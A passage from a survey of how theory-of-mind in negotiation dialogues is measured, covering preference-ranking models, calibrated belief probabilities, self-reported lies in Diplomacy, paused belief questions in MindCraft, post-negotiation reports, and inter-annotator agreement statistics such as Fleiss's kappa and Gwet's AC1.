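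The best version used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to encode each message. A further layer combined the message with earlier ones and produced a score between 0 and 1 for food, water and firewood. Sorting the three scores gives the predicted ranking. During training, the researchers compared the scores two at a time. If the partner ranks item A above item B, the training penalty for that pair is:

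max(0, 0.3 − (score of A − score of B))

There is no penalty if the item that should rank higher scores at least 0.3 more than the other. If food should rank above water and their scores are 0.7 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. If those scores are swapped, it is 0.5. The researchers preferred this to treating the six possible orders as unrelated categories, because swapping two neighbouring items is a smaller error than reversing the whole order.

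They also added training data from two other sources. In 4,074 DealOrNoDeal dialogues, they replaced books with food, hats with water and balls with firewood. They also built short artificial dialogues from the reasons CaSiNo participants had written before negotiating. These paired a reason for the High item with one for the Low item, or Medium with Low. They left out High with Medium because they saw no difference between the reasons people gave for their top two items.

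After five messages from the partner, the model got the whole ranking right for 63.6% of examples and the top item right for 82.8%, compared with about 17% and 33% for guessing. The prepared reasons barely separate the top two items, so the conversations must contain better evidence of what people want most, such as direct statements and offers. A version trained only on the converted DealOrNoDeal dialogues, with no campsite negotiations, got 45.2% of the rankings right. Those dialogues are mostly bare offers, so a model can apparently infer a good deal about people's priorities from the quantities they ask for.

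One of the researchers, an expert, did the same task on 100 dialogues. After reading nearly all of each conversation, she got 75% of the assigned rankings right, against 66% for the model. When she was unsure, she could name several orders and the study used one of them at random, so some of her correct answers were luck. If the NegotiationToM annotators were about as accurate as she was, roughly one in four of their final rankings would be incomplete or differ from the assigned one. Comparing the two sets of labels, which are both public, would give the true figure.

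Some of these failures are unavoidable, because negotiators may spend their first messages on small talk or discuss only their favourite item. The model also struggled when people stated preferences indirectly in a long reply, and when sympathy for their partner led them to give away an item they valued. Chawla and colleagues say that the expert found these cases easier.

The model did better when the two negotiators had the same preference order (68.8%) than when they had the most to gain from trading (60.3%). The researchers suggest that people whose wants conflict state preferences and make offers more often, which gives the model more evidence. Another possible explanation is that the model confuses one speaker's wants with the other's, which would still produce the right answer when both have the same order.

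### Giving each order a probability

A single predicted ranking doesn't show how sure the model is. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) present BOND, a system that assigns a probability to each of the six possible rankings at every turn. A "teacher" language model with 8 billion parameters scores how well the dialogue fits each ranking, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers then trained a "student" model of the same size to write out the probabilities itself, along with its next move.

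They measured the quality of the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared error over the six orders:

Brier score = [(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p₆ − y₆)²] ÷ 6

Here p is the probability the model gives to an order, and y is 1 for the partner's assigned order and 0 for the other five. A lower score is better. A model with no information about the partner's order should give each order a probability of 1/6. Its squared error is then 25/36 on the true order and 1/36 on each of the other five. These add up to 30/36, and dividing by six gives a score of 5/36, or about 0.139.

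Suppose a model gives 60% to the order food > firewood > water, 20% to firewood > food > water, and 5% to each of the remaining four orders. If the first order is the assigned one, the squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and four times 0.0025. Their sum is 0.21, and dividing by the six orders gives a Brier score of 0.035. If the assigned order is firewood > food > water, the same probabilities score 0.168, which is worse than giving all six orders equal probability. A model that gives 100% to a wrong order scores 0.333.

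Cui and Lin tested their models on 1,054 turns from 150 dialogues that they had kept out of training.

| Source of the probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.085 |
| Student | 0.114 |
| Keyword rules | 0.134 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.139 |
| Prompted 70-billion-parameter model | 0.194 |

A reader who always narrowed the orders down to two, including the right one, and split the probability evenly between them would score 0.083. Narrowing them down to three in the same way would give 0.111. On average, the teacher did about as well as a reader left with two candidates, and the student about as well as one left with three.

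The student was somewhat overconfident, which the averages don't show. Its mean confidence was 72.5%, but its most probable order was correct on only 51.8% of turns. On the opening turn it scored 0.146, worse than if it had given every order equal probability, so it favored particular orders before it had much evidence. In NegotiationToM, the answer at that point would often be "Not Given".

The 70-billion-parameter model, a 2024 version of Llama 3.3, scored poorly partly because of how the researchers obtained its probabilities. They asked it for a ranking five times and used each order's share of the votes as its probability, so five identical wrong answers counted as complete certainty. A model that always put 100% on one order would score 0.194 if it was right about 42% of the time, far more often than by guessing. The model could therefore have inferred a lot about the partner, even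 though its vote shares were unreliable as probabilities.

Its accuracy supports this. The prompted model got 37.3% of complete rankings right, compared with 48.7% for the RoBERTa model and 53.8% for another 8-billion-parameter model, neither the teacher nor the student, that Cui and Lin trained to predict the ranking directly. Chance is 16.7%. These figures are weighted averages over the partner's first five messages, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so early predictions count most. That is why the RoBERTa model's figure is lower here than its 63.6% after five messages.

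Cui and Lin describe the teacher as Bayesian, meaning that it starts with equal probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. However, its language model processes the whole dialogue again each turn and combines most of the evidence itself. When the researchers had it score only the newest message and multiplied the results together, the probabilities were worse than equal ones at every setting they tried. This fits the way people state preferences in these dialogues, where a message like "I really need food too" is hard to interpret without the one it answers.

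Answering in probabilities also lets a model express doubt, which the NegotiationToM labels don't allow. A model could say that food is probably first and leave the other two places open. But if the answer key is the assigned ranking, even a perfect reader would score badly on the first turn. A fair test would have to compare models with the best score a reader could get at each point in the dialogue, which is unknown.

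### Correct beliefs and unrelated actions

BOND also includes a planner, which lists every way of dividing the supplies and scores each one by adding the agent's points to the partner's expected points. Cui and Lin used it to check whether the student's actions followed from its stated beliefs. They examined 181 turns that required a decision, such as whether to accept an offer.

| Student's most probable order | Action matched the planner | Action did not match |
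|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 67 |
| Wrong | 27 | 38 |

On 67 turns, the student had the right belief about its partner but did something the planner would not have recommended. On 27 turns, it had the wrong belief and acted consistently with it. Its actions did not match its belief 58% of the time, whether the belief was right or wrong.

The planner is a debatable standard because it values the partner's points as highly as the agent's own, and few people bargain that way. In a second test that avoids this problem, the researchers replaced the student's stated probabilities with complete certainty in the true order, then let it continue. Its action changed on only 1.5% of turns, and on 1.8% when they inserted a badly wrong order instead. The student had evidently learned to report beliefs and choose actions as two separate tasks.

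Human negotiators may connect the two more closely than this small model did. Still, the result means that a correct answer about a partner's ranking is weak evidence that a model can use the information. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, when they trained a small model on six bargaining and scheduling tasks, including CaSiNo. Skill at predicting the other side's next action was associated with better outcomes, but skill at inferring the other side's preferences was not.

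### When the labelled ranking changes

In the dialogue that Chan and colleagues print, the annotators ranked the second speaker's desires as food, firewood, water after the third round and as firewood, food, water after the fourth. The first speaker's belief label changes in the same way, which Chan and colleagues present as an example of a belief developing as information arrives. But the second speaker's assigned ranking never changed, so at least one of the two desire labels must differ from it.

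In the third round, the second speaker said they needed food too, but asked for more firewood than food. The first speaker opened the fourth round by refusing, and offered two packages of food "if you really need it" in exchange for two bottles of water and all the firewood. The second speaker then asked for all the firewood, one package of food and one bottle of water, and pointed out that the first speaker was close to the forest and wouldn't need firewood.

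The table shows how many points each proposal would have earned the second speaker under the two labelled rankings.

| Proposal | Second speaker would get | Points if food is first | Points if firewood is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second speaker, round 3 | 3 firewood, 2 food, 1 water | 25 | 26 |
| First speaker, round 4 | 0 firewood, 2 food, 1 water | 13 | 11 |
| Second speaker, round 4 | 3 firewood, 1 food, 1 water | 20 | 22 |

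The second speaker may have been making a concession. On this reading, food was their top priority throughout, but the first speaker had asked for food and shown little interest in firewood. Giving up a bundle of firewood would have done little to win the first speaker over, so the second speaker gave up a package of food and still earned 20 points. The round 3 label would then be right, and the round 4 label would be wrong because it records a concession as a preference.

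The second speaker may instead have been bluffing. If firewood was their top priority all along, "I really need food too" exaggerated their interest in food, and they could later give up a package of it and make that look like a sacrifice. The label for round 4 would then be right, and the earlier label would record what the speaker wanted the partner to think. Even so, the statement need not have been a lie, because food, their second priority, was still worth 4 points a package.

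The label may also have changed only because the annotators relied on different evidence in each round. The speaker asked for more firewood than food in both rounds. In round 3 the annotators gave more weight to the statement about food, and in round 4, when the speaker didn't repeat it, they gave more weight to the offer. This is the best explanation of the change, and it is compatible with either a concession or a bluff.

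The annotators did not apply the same rule to the first speaker. In round 4, that speaker proposed a split that would have left them with three firewood, two water and one food. If quantities show preferences, the speaker wanted firewood most and food least, the reverse of their label (food, water, firewood). The annotators reasonably left the label unchanged, since the speaker had said earlier that food mattered more than firewood and was now saying what they wanted in return for giving up some food. But the annotators treated the second speaker's offer as evidence of a new ranking, even though it was also a response to a refusal.

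The first speaker's sudden demand for all the firewood looks more like a bluff than anything the second speaker did. The first speaker had little use for the firewood and knew the second speaker wanted it, so asking for it gave them something to trade. In the remark about the forest, the second speaker used the first speaker's earlier words to argue against this demand.

Chan and colleagues do not print the assigned rankings beside the dialogue, but a researcher could look them up in CaSiNo. If the second speaker's order was food, firewood, water, the speaker was probably making a concession. If it was firewood, food, water, the earlier statement was either an exaggeration or a loose way of saying that food mattered too, and the ranking alone could not show which.

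Partners may also read offers differently from annotators. In *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations*, Johnson and Gratch (2020) found that people seemed to become more confused about a computer negotiator's perspective when it conveyed its preferences implicitly, although they reached better outcomes. An annotator who infers a ranking from an offer should therefore be cautious about assuming that the partner did too.

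### Pretending to want the same things

O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied false claims about priorities in negotiations that included an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome. A negotiator who notices this can pretend to want the opposite, then "give in" and ask for something in return. Participants did this in 28% of the laboratory negotiations. O'Connor and Carnevale distinguish active misstatement from omission, in which the negotiator conceals the shared interest when the other side happens to make a favourable offer. Omission is harder to detect in a transcript because it involves no false statement.

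Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out how a self-interested negotiator should lie to a typical person. The negotiator first tries to learn the other side's priorities while revealing little, then claims false priorities that make the best deal for the negotiator look fair and efficient to the other side.

In one example, a man and a woman divide a basket of three apples and three oranges. He values every piece at $5. She values apples at $10 each and doesn't want the oranges. If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and gives him the remaining apple and all the oranges, which is worth $20 to each of them. If she claims to like all fruit equally, he will think three pieces each is fair. She then takes the three apples, worth $30 to her, and leaves him the oranges, worth $15 to him.

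Gratch and colleagues describe a "fixed-pie lie", in which a negotiator finds out what the other side wants and claims to want the same. The lie is believable because it fits the fixed-pie bias that many negotiators already have. If the liar knows how the other side ranks the items and there is an equal quantity of each, no other false ranking does better. In simulations where the liar had to discover the ranking by asking questions and offering information in return, the lie usually benefited the liar, but honesty sometimes did better.

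They then tested whether people fall for it, using 75 participants from Mechanical Turk. Each participant read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit, imagined being one of the negotiators, and decided whether to accept the other side's offer. The three versions of the dialogue had the same offer and differed only in what the other side said about its own preferences.

| What the other side said about its preferences | Accepted the offer | Fairness (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) |
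|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed to share the participant's | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Told the truth | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

The participants accepted the liar's offer more often and thought it fairer, and they trusted the liar about as much as the honest negotiator. Each group had only about 25 people, and nobody had a real deal at stake. The researchers wrote the lies, so the experiment shows that people believe such claims but not how often negotiators make them. Nazari and Gratch, in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, later compared the theory with a large collection of face-to-face negotiations. They report that the theory captured how dishonest negotiators won while seeming fair, and that software could detect signals from the deceivers.

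Campsite negotiators had less to gain from this lie. Suppose one camper ranks firewood first, water second and food last, and their partner ranks them in reverse. In the fairest efficient deals, each takes all of their favourite item and they split the water two to one, so one scores 23 and the other 19. If the camper who wants firewood claims to have the same ranking as their partner, they can ask for all the firewood and two bottles of water. This deal appears to give them 17 points and their partner 19, but it is really worth 23 to them. The lie therefore gains them at most one extra bottle, worth 4 points or 33 cents. The 28% found in the laboratory is a poor guide to how often people lied in CaSiNo, where every item was also worth something to both sides.

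Milder misstatements do occur. Before the negotiation that Chawla and colleagues print in full, the second camper explained their low ranking of water by writing "We don't drink water that often." They then told their partner that "Water is a little important to us too" and suggested splitting it or getting more food in return. A reader who saw only the dialogue would probably believe this message, but the assigned ranking and the written reason make it look like an attempt to get more in exchange for something the camper could easily do without.

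A researcher could search CaSiNo for other statements that conflict with the speaker's assigned ranking. Gratch and colleagues suggest that a gap between what negotiators say and what they offer can also indicate deception, but it may have another explanation. The second speaker in the NegotiationToM example says they need food but asks for more firewood, and may only be asking for what the partner seems willing to give up.

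### What the assigned ranking leaves out

The assigned ranking is precise but covers only part of what a theory-of-mind test measures. A negotiator's ranking determines which beliefs about their priorities are true, but not what anyone believed. If a camper ranks water last, their partner may know this, assume the opposite or not have thought about it. BOND's probabilities don't establish what anyone believed either. They are a model's estimate of one negotiator's priorities, and Cui and Lin warn against treating them as a direct measurement of a person's mental state.

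Campers with the same ranking can also have different intentions. One who ranks water last might say so at once to build trust, while another might hide it in order to trade the water for food.

The assigned ranking also misses changes of mind, because it stays fixed. Participants sometimes gave up their most valuable item because a partner's story moved them. They may have come to care more about helping the partner than about getting the item, but an answer key based on the ranking would still put that item first. The key also doesn't show whether a speaker gave up food out of kindness or had only pretended to need it. Somebody would have to ask the speaker.

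## Reports by the speakers themselves

A speaker's report is a participant's own statement of what they thought, wanted or meant. It can cover things that appear in neither the transcript nor an assigned ranking. Its reliability depends a good deal on when the researcher asks for it, because asking during the conversation can change what is said, and asking at the end relies on the speaker's memory.

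### Marking lies in Diplomacy

The best-known negotiation data of this kind come from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War. The players arrange alliances and moves in private conversations, then write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once. Promises aren't binding, so each player has to decide whom to believe.

For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues collected 17,289 messages from 12 games between members of the Diplomacy community. The sender of each message marked whether it was truthful, and the receiver marked whether they believed it, giving four possible combinations. The players worked from a definition, quoted in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), that people typically lie by saying what they know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener.

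| | Receiver believed the message | Receiver thought it was a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sender was truthful | Justified trust | False belief: the receiver doubts an honest message |
| Sender lied | False belief: the receiver is deceived | Detected lie |

In the Sally and Anne story, we know that Sally's belief is false because the narrator says where the marble is. In Diplomacy, the sender's and receiver's marks together show when a belief is false in a real conversation. A reader can't establish either kind of false belief from the transcript alone, because a good lie looks like an honest message and a suspicious receiver may reply as if they believed the message.

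*LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), a work on lie detection, includes a conversation in which England and France agree to keep their fleets out of the English Channel. France then mentions that Germany wanted France to attack England, and England answers that Germany had been behaving oddly and that "I suspect we're being played". An "AI Commentary" below the conversation calls France's message a lie and says that France was the one who wanted to attack. That may be right, but the conversation doesn't establish it, because Germany could have made the suggestion in a separate chat. England seems to believe the story, but might have written the same reply while doubting it, to keep France talking. France's own mark on the message would show whether France was lying, and England's would show whether England believed it.

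Senders marked about 5% of the messages as lies, and receivers missed most of those lies. A model that used the conversation and the balance of power between the two players predicted lies nearly as well as the receivers. Accuracy is a poor measure because a model that labeled every message truthful would be right about 95% of the time.

Each game has 21 pairs of players, so the average pair exchanged about 69 messages. At a rate of 5% per message, three or four of those were lies. This per-message rate therefore can't be compared directly with the 28% of laboratory negotiations in which someone misrepresented a shared interest.

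Many of the lies have little to do with bargaining. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorts them by type, and the type closest to negotiation, "deceptive moves", makes up less than 1.7% of all messages and at most about a third of the lies. The proportion of lies also depends heavily on how researchers select messages. Experts had written out the negotiating content of 344 messages in logical form, and 59 of these (17%) were lies, compared with 80 (8%) of 1,000 messages sampled from the rest of the data. A model's scores on two such samples would not be comparable.

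### What a lie mark leaves out

According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, some top Diplomacy players deliberately mislead others without saying anything untrue, and the speakers' marks miss this kind of deception. The marks also need care when compared with broken promises, because a player who promises support and then attacks may have been lying from the start or may have changed their mind later. Only a mark made at the time of the promise can distinguish the two. If the player then apologises for mistyping the order, the apology may itself be a lie to cover up the betrayal.

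The receiver's mark records a belief about the sender's honesty, which is narrower than a belief about what the sender will do. Suppose Germany promises not to attack France and marks the promise as a lie, while France marks it as true. If Germany later decides that attacking is not worth it, France was wrong about Germany's sincerity but right about what would happen. Neither mark shows whether Germany thought France believed the promise, so the marks cannot be used to test inferences about what the sender thought the receiver believed.

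Asking for the marks may also have affected play. In ordinary bargaining, people probably accept many statements without considering whether they are lies. Having to judge every message reminds receivers that each one might be a lie, so they may have formed some of the recorded beliefs only because they were asked for them.

The same method would be awkward to use in the campsite negotiations. A camper might invent two hungry teenage sons to justify ranking food first. The story is false, but the software did assign food as that camper's top priority, so the partner correctly learns what the camper wants most. Some campers would mark this as a lie and others would consider it part of the role, so researchers would have to ask about the story and the preference separately.

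### Pausing a game to ask about beliefs

A lie mark covers a single message. In *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) asked people more directly what their partners knew and were doing. Pairs of players worked in the block-building video game Minecraft to produce a particular material by mining and stacking blocks. Each player usually had only part of the recipe and tools that worked on only some blocks, so they had to share information by text chat. Both players wanted the same result and had no reason to conceal anything, so this is not bargaining, but the method is still relevant because it samples beliefs during a conversation.

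Every 75 seconds, the game paused and each player answered three questions. They covered whether a player had already made a certain material, whether a player knew how to make another, and what a player was making at that moment. The questions were paired, so when one player got "Have you created Blue Wool?", the other got "Has the other player made Blue Wool until now?" Play resumed once both had answered.

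MindCraft pairs answers from two people who have seen different things. This solves a problem with the belief labels in NegotiationToM, which come from the same annotators and the same text as the desire labels.

Across 100 games played by 29 people, partners agreed about 80% of the time on which materials they had completed, and this changed little during a game. Agreement on what a player was currently making averaged around 12% at the start and rose to over 60% by the end. An answer key that assumed every player knew what their partner was making would have been wrong about most of the early answers.

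A mismatch does not always mean that one player holds a false belief. Players chose from 21 materials to describe the current task, so one might name the final product while the partner named an ingredient for it. Partners can also agree and both be wrong. Bara and colleagues use agreement to measure common ground, the understanding that two people share, and it measures that better than it measures who was right.

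A pilot of 32 games suggests that people need to talk to know what a partner is doing, even when both have the same information. Pairs with identical recipes and tools exchanged 10 messages on average and agreed about current tasks only 18% of the time, while pairs whose recipes and tools both differed exchanged 28 messages and agreed 31% of the time. Each arrangement had only eight games, so the exact figures mean little, but Bara and colleagues found the same pattern in the full set, where players who disagreed about a current task had exchanged fewer messages than players who agreed.

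Bara and colleagues also had models answer in place of one player and compared the answers with the other player's report. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong answers. The best scores were 0.54 for completed materials, 0.49 for the partner's knowledge and 0.09 for the current task. These were small models from 2021, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. The more lasting result is that the best model for completed materials used only the video of the game, not the chat. People form some beliefs from what they see, and a reader with only the transcript would miss the evidence for them.

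The pauses are the main weakness. A player who is asked whether their partner can make yellow wool learns that yellow wool may matter, and can bring it up as soon as the game resumes. Pairs could play up to five games, so players also learned which questions to expect. Bara and colleagues found that partners who agreed about a completed material exchanged more messages after the pause than partners who disagreed, although the two groups had not differed before it. They suggest that partners who agree go on to elaborate their plan. The question itself may have prompted some of the extra talk, but every game had pauses, so it is impossible to tell how much.

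Interruptions would probably do more harm in a negotiation. A camper with the fixed-pie bias who has to state which item the partner values most may realize they don't know and ask the partner, which would correct the false belief that the interruption was meant to record.

Reports collected this way also cover only what the researchers thought to ask. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023), which builds on MindCraft to study how partners work out a complete joint plan, notes that the original labels cover only the three kinds of question. Outside annotators can label an old transcript to answer a new question, but nobody can ask the players what they were thinking in a game they finished years ago.

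### Asking after the deal

Asking speakers questions after the conversation leaves it undisturbed. But the satisfaction and liking ratings that Chawla and colleagues collected in CaSiNo are a weaker kind of report than the marks in Diplomacy, because the ratings are not about what anyone wanted or believed.

Points were only moderately correlated with satisfaction, explaining about 14% of its variation, and less correlated with liking (0.276), explaining about 8%. The two ratings were much more closely correlated with each other (0.702), sharing about half their variation. They seem to reflect a general feeling about the encounter. Someone who enjoyed the conversation may be happy with a mediocre deal, and someone who got a good deal may feel warmly towards the person who agreed to it.

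The ratings offer a rough check on how partners received the strategies that outsiders labelled. Speakers who appealed to fairness more often (a correlation of −0.180) or played down their partner's needs (−0.151) were liked less, and those who made small talk were liked slightly more (0.127). This fits Chawla and colleagues' decision to treat appeals to fairness as self-interested. But the dislike may have come first, since people also complain about fairness when a negotiation is already going badly. A partner's reaction is also not evidence of what the speaker intended.

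Some of the written feedback is closer to what a theory-of-mind test needs. One participant wrote, "My partner had better reasons for needing the firewood." Another said their best move had been asking about preferences, because the partner turned out not to want firewood, which was the participant's own top priority. The first comment suggests that the partner's reasons persuaded the participant, and in the second, the participant reports a belief about the partner. Neither would be visible in the assigned rankings. However, these are hand-picked answers to general questions about the experience, and most participants were never asked for anything so specific.

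In KODIS, by contrast, Hale and colleagues had every participant rank the partner's priorities. The distance between this ranking and the partner's actual priorities measures how well the participant understood the partner. Participants also rated ten statements about tactics, including "I expressed frustration" and "The OTHER PARTY expressed frustration". As in Diplomacy, a researcher can compare how people described their own behaviour with how their partners perceived it.

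Hale and colleagues also had participants rank their own priorities after the dispute, as an attention check, and compared the answers with the points they had allocated beforehand. A mismatch may mean that someone wasn't paying attention or that the argument changed what they cared about, and a single question at the end does not distinguish the two.

The larger limitation is that participants report after they have seen every offer and concession, and they may remember having understood their partner all along. A buyer who spent most of the argument assuming that the seller cared about money may report correctly afterwards that the seller wanted an apology. The report is a good label for the final state of the conversation, but it can't provide the round-by-round labels that NegotiationToM uses.

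### Private thoughts in newer collections

The newest large collection of speakers' reports comes from conversations with chatbots. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people use AI models for tasks of their own choosing. The participants wrote 10,174 notes, which the chatbot could not see, about why they sent a message or what they thought of the reply. Jin and colleagues found 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in the notes and only 450 in the messages from the same conversations. The participants were not bargaining and had little reason to bluff or to spare a chatbot's feelings, so negotiators may well hide more.

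Three leading models of early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) tried to infer the notes from the conversations. Another model scored how closely their guesses matched the notes, from 1 for no overlap to 5 for full coverage. The averages were 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for their reactions. Jin and colleagues say the scores are low because the same messages are compatible with several thoughts. If so, a perfect reader would also score below 5, by an unknown amount. A benchmark that uses speakers' reports as its answer key can therefore mark a model wrong for failing to find something that is not in the text, as can one that uses assigned preferences.

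Other recent work comes closer to conversation between two people with opposing aims. In *DEBATE* (2025), participants discussed a statement with a series of partners and reported how far they agreed with it before and after. Those reports show whether people changed their minds, but not what they thought their partners believed. Turing's *Building 2,000+ Human-Grounded Theory-of-Mind Dialogues for Persuasion Research* describes debates in which both participants privately wrote down, at fixed points, their own beliefs, emotions and goals and those they attributed to the other person. Turing, a company that sells such data, offers samples under a non-disclosure agreement. Its account includes no figures on how accurate the participants were, so it provides evidence that the design is workable but none about negotiators.

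One worry about that design is that reviewers rejected tasks in which the private reflections mostly restated the conversation. This stops people from filling in the boxes carelessly, but sometimes a person has no thoughts beyond what they have said. If participants know that such an answer will be rejected, they have a reason to invent something, and the data will exaggerate the gap between speech and thought.

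### What speakers cannot report

Even willing participants can report only what they are aware of. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their notes miss unconscious judgements, and that expecting to write a note may sharpen or polarise someone's reasoning. Bargaining adds a motive for self-deception. A negotiator who has argued for ten minutes that they need the firewood may come to believe it, and one who gave way under pressure may prefer to say they were being generous. Both reports would be sincere, so promising confidentiality or paying for honesty would not correct them.

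Speakers' reports are stronger evidence of their beliefs than of their motives. People can usually say which item they think their partner wants most, and a researcher can compare the answer with the partner's assigned ranking. The answer is direct evidence of what the speaker believed, even if the belief was wrong. Researchers have nothing comparable to check reports of motives against. A camper's statement that they gave up food out of kindness deserves more weight than an annotator's guess, but it does not prove that kindness was the motive.

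Reports also take a lot of work to collect. Bara and colleagues recorded more than 12 hours of play over video conference and got about 1,200 pairs of answers. The NegotiationToM annotators could work from existing conversations. Nobody can add speakers' reports to those conversations now, so a benchmark that uses them would need new negotiations.

A new campsite study could disrupt the negotiation less by asking each pair only once, after a randomly chosen round. Each camper would rank the items as they think their partner does, or answer "I don't know". Unlike Not Given, that answer would mean the camper had no view. If the software skipped the question for half the pairs, the researchers could measure how much it changed the negotiation by comparing the two groups' deals and messages.

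## How far annotators agree, and what agreement shows

Outside readers assigned the NegotiationToM labels, and nobody asked the campers what they wanted or believed. To support the quality of the desire and belief labels, Chan and colleagues rely mainly on inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent annotators give the same label. They describe the agreement as high. Checking that requires estimating how often annotators would match by chance.

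### Correcting for lucky matches

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. But if one label is very common, two people who never read the texts could match most of the time just by using it. Most agreement statistics therefore have this form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The statistics differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

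Fleiss's kappa is for a panel of annotators. Suppose n people label each item, and n_ij of them give item i the label j. The agreement on item i is the share of pairs of annotators who match:

P_i = [n_i1(n_i1 − 1) + n_i2(n_i2 − 1) + …] ÷ [n(n − 1)]

If four of five annotators answer "food" and one answers "water", P_i is (4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 4), or 0.6. The observed agreement P is the average over all items. For chance agreement, let p_j be the share of all the labels that are j:

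P_e = p₁² + p₂² + …

κ = (P − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing between agreement measures, James (2026) notes that Fleiss's kappa assumes every item has the same number of labels. Fleiss's kappa also treats all disagreements as equally bad, so it suits a fixed panel of annotators choosing between unordered categories.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

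α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the average observed disagreement, and D_e is the average expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. Alpha allows for missing labels and any number of annotators. Researchers can also weight disagreements by how serious they are, for example by counting a swap of two neighbouring items in a ranking as less serious than a complete reversal. With unordered categories and no missing labels, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss's kappa.

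The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for data in which one label dominates. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance, where K is the number of possible labels:

P_e = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …] ÷ (K − 1)

### When one label dominates

Suppose two annotators answer yes or no for 100 items and agree on 90. Each says "yes" to five of the ten items they disagree on. The table compares a case where the 90 agreed answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no" with one where they are all "yes".

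| | Even labels | Skewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 90 |
| Both say no | 45 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the skewed case, each annotator says "yes" 95 times. Chance agreement for kappa is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly more than the annotators' actual agreement. For AC1, it is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is about −0.05.

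Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. The paper reports 84% agreement, a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. (The 84% must count only trials on which all three agreed, because AC1 can't exceed the pairwise agreement used to calculate it.) The paper recommends AC1 in general, since kappa would make good agreement look worthless.

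The low kappa is still informative. One of the three evaluators never answered "community", so the panel never agreed unanimously on a community trial. In the example above, the annotators never agree on a "no" either. If the purpose is to find the "no" items, they have not shown that they can.

AC1 can also be high when annotators ignore the items. If two people answered "yes" at random 95% of the time, they would match on about 90.5% of items and AC1 would be about 0.90. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) simulated annotators who assigned a label at random to either 80% or 20% of items. AC1 averaged about 0.53 in both cases, while a Fleiss-type coefficient stayed close to zero.

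The reasoning behind AC1 doesn't fit the skewed example well. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*, Gwet assumed that annotators always get easy items right and guess on hard ones, with each option equally likely. Ten disagreements would then imply about 20 hard items, and both annotators should have guessed "no" on about five of them, but in the example they never both answer "no".

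The dispute over kappa is partly about its purpose. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports Gwet's objection that kappa estimates chance agreement as if annotators had assigned every label at random. It also quotes Kraemer and colleagues' reply that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the subjects are nearly all alike. For a theory-of-mind benchmark, kappa or alpha is the better main measure, because the rarer labels are often the ones that require an inference. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main measure in advance and reporting raw agreement and the frequency of each label beside it.

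Those frequencies matter for NegotiationToM because of its Not Given label. In the opening rounds, annotators may give almost no other answer, so kappa for those rounds alone could be near zero even if they nearly always agree. Pooling all the rounds can instead raise kappa. Suppose that half the texts are openings that everyone marks Not Given. In the other half, the labels are spread evenly over food, water and firewood, and annotators match 80% of the time. Kappa is then 0.85 for all the texts but only 0.70 for the half where annotators have to infer a preference. Chan and colleagues don't report agreement by round, so it is unknown how much of their figure comes from easy openings.

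### Agreement on wants and beliefs

Chan and colleagues report an overall Fleiss's kappa of 79.03% for the desire and belief labels, and a separate kappa for each place in the ranking.

| Kappa (%) | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 83.02 | 72.23 | 79.32 |
| Belief | 85.25 | 74.03 | 78.81 |

The plain average of the six is 78.78, so they must have calculated the overall figure in some other way.

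Researchers often label such numbers using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". On that scale, agreement is almost perfect for the High item and substantial for the others. But Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out. The differences in agreement between the places are more informative than these labels.

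The Medium item has the lowest agreement for both desire and belief. One reason is that people say what they need most and what they can do without, but rarely state their second priority, so annotators have to infer it by elimination or from the quantities in an offer. Medium is also open to more kinds of disagreement. Two annotators who order the top two items differently will disagree on High and Medium, and two who order the bottom two differently will disagree on Medium and Low.

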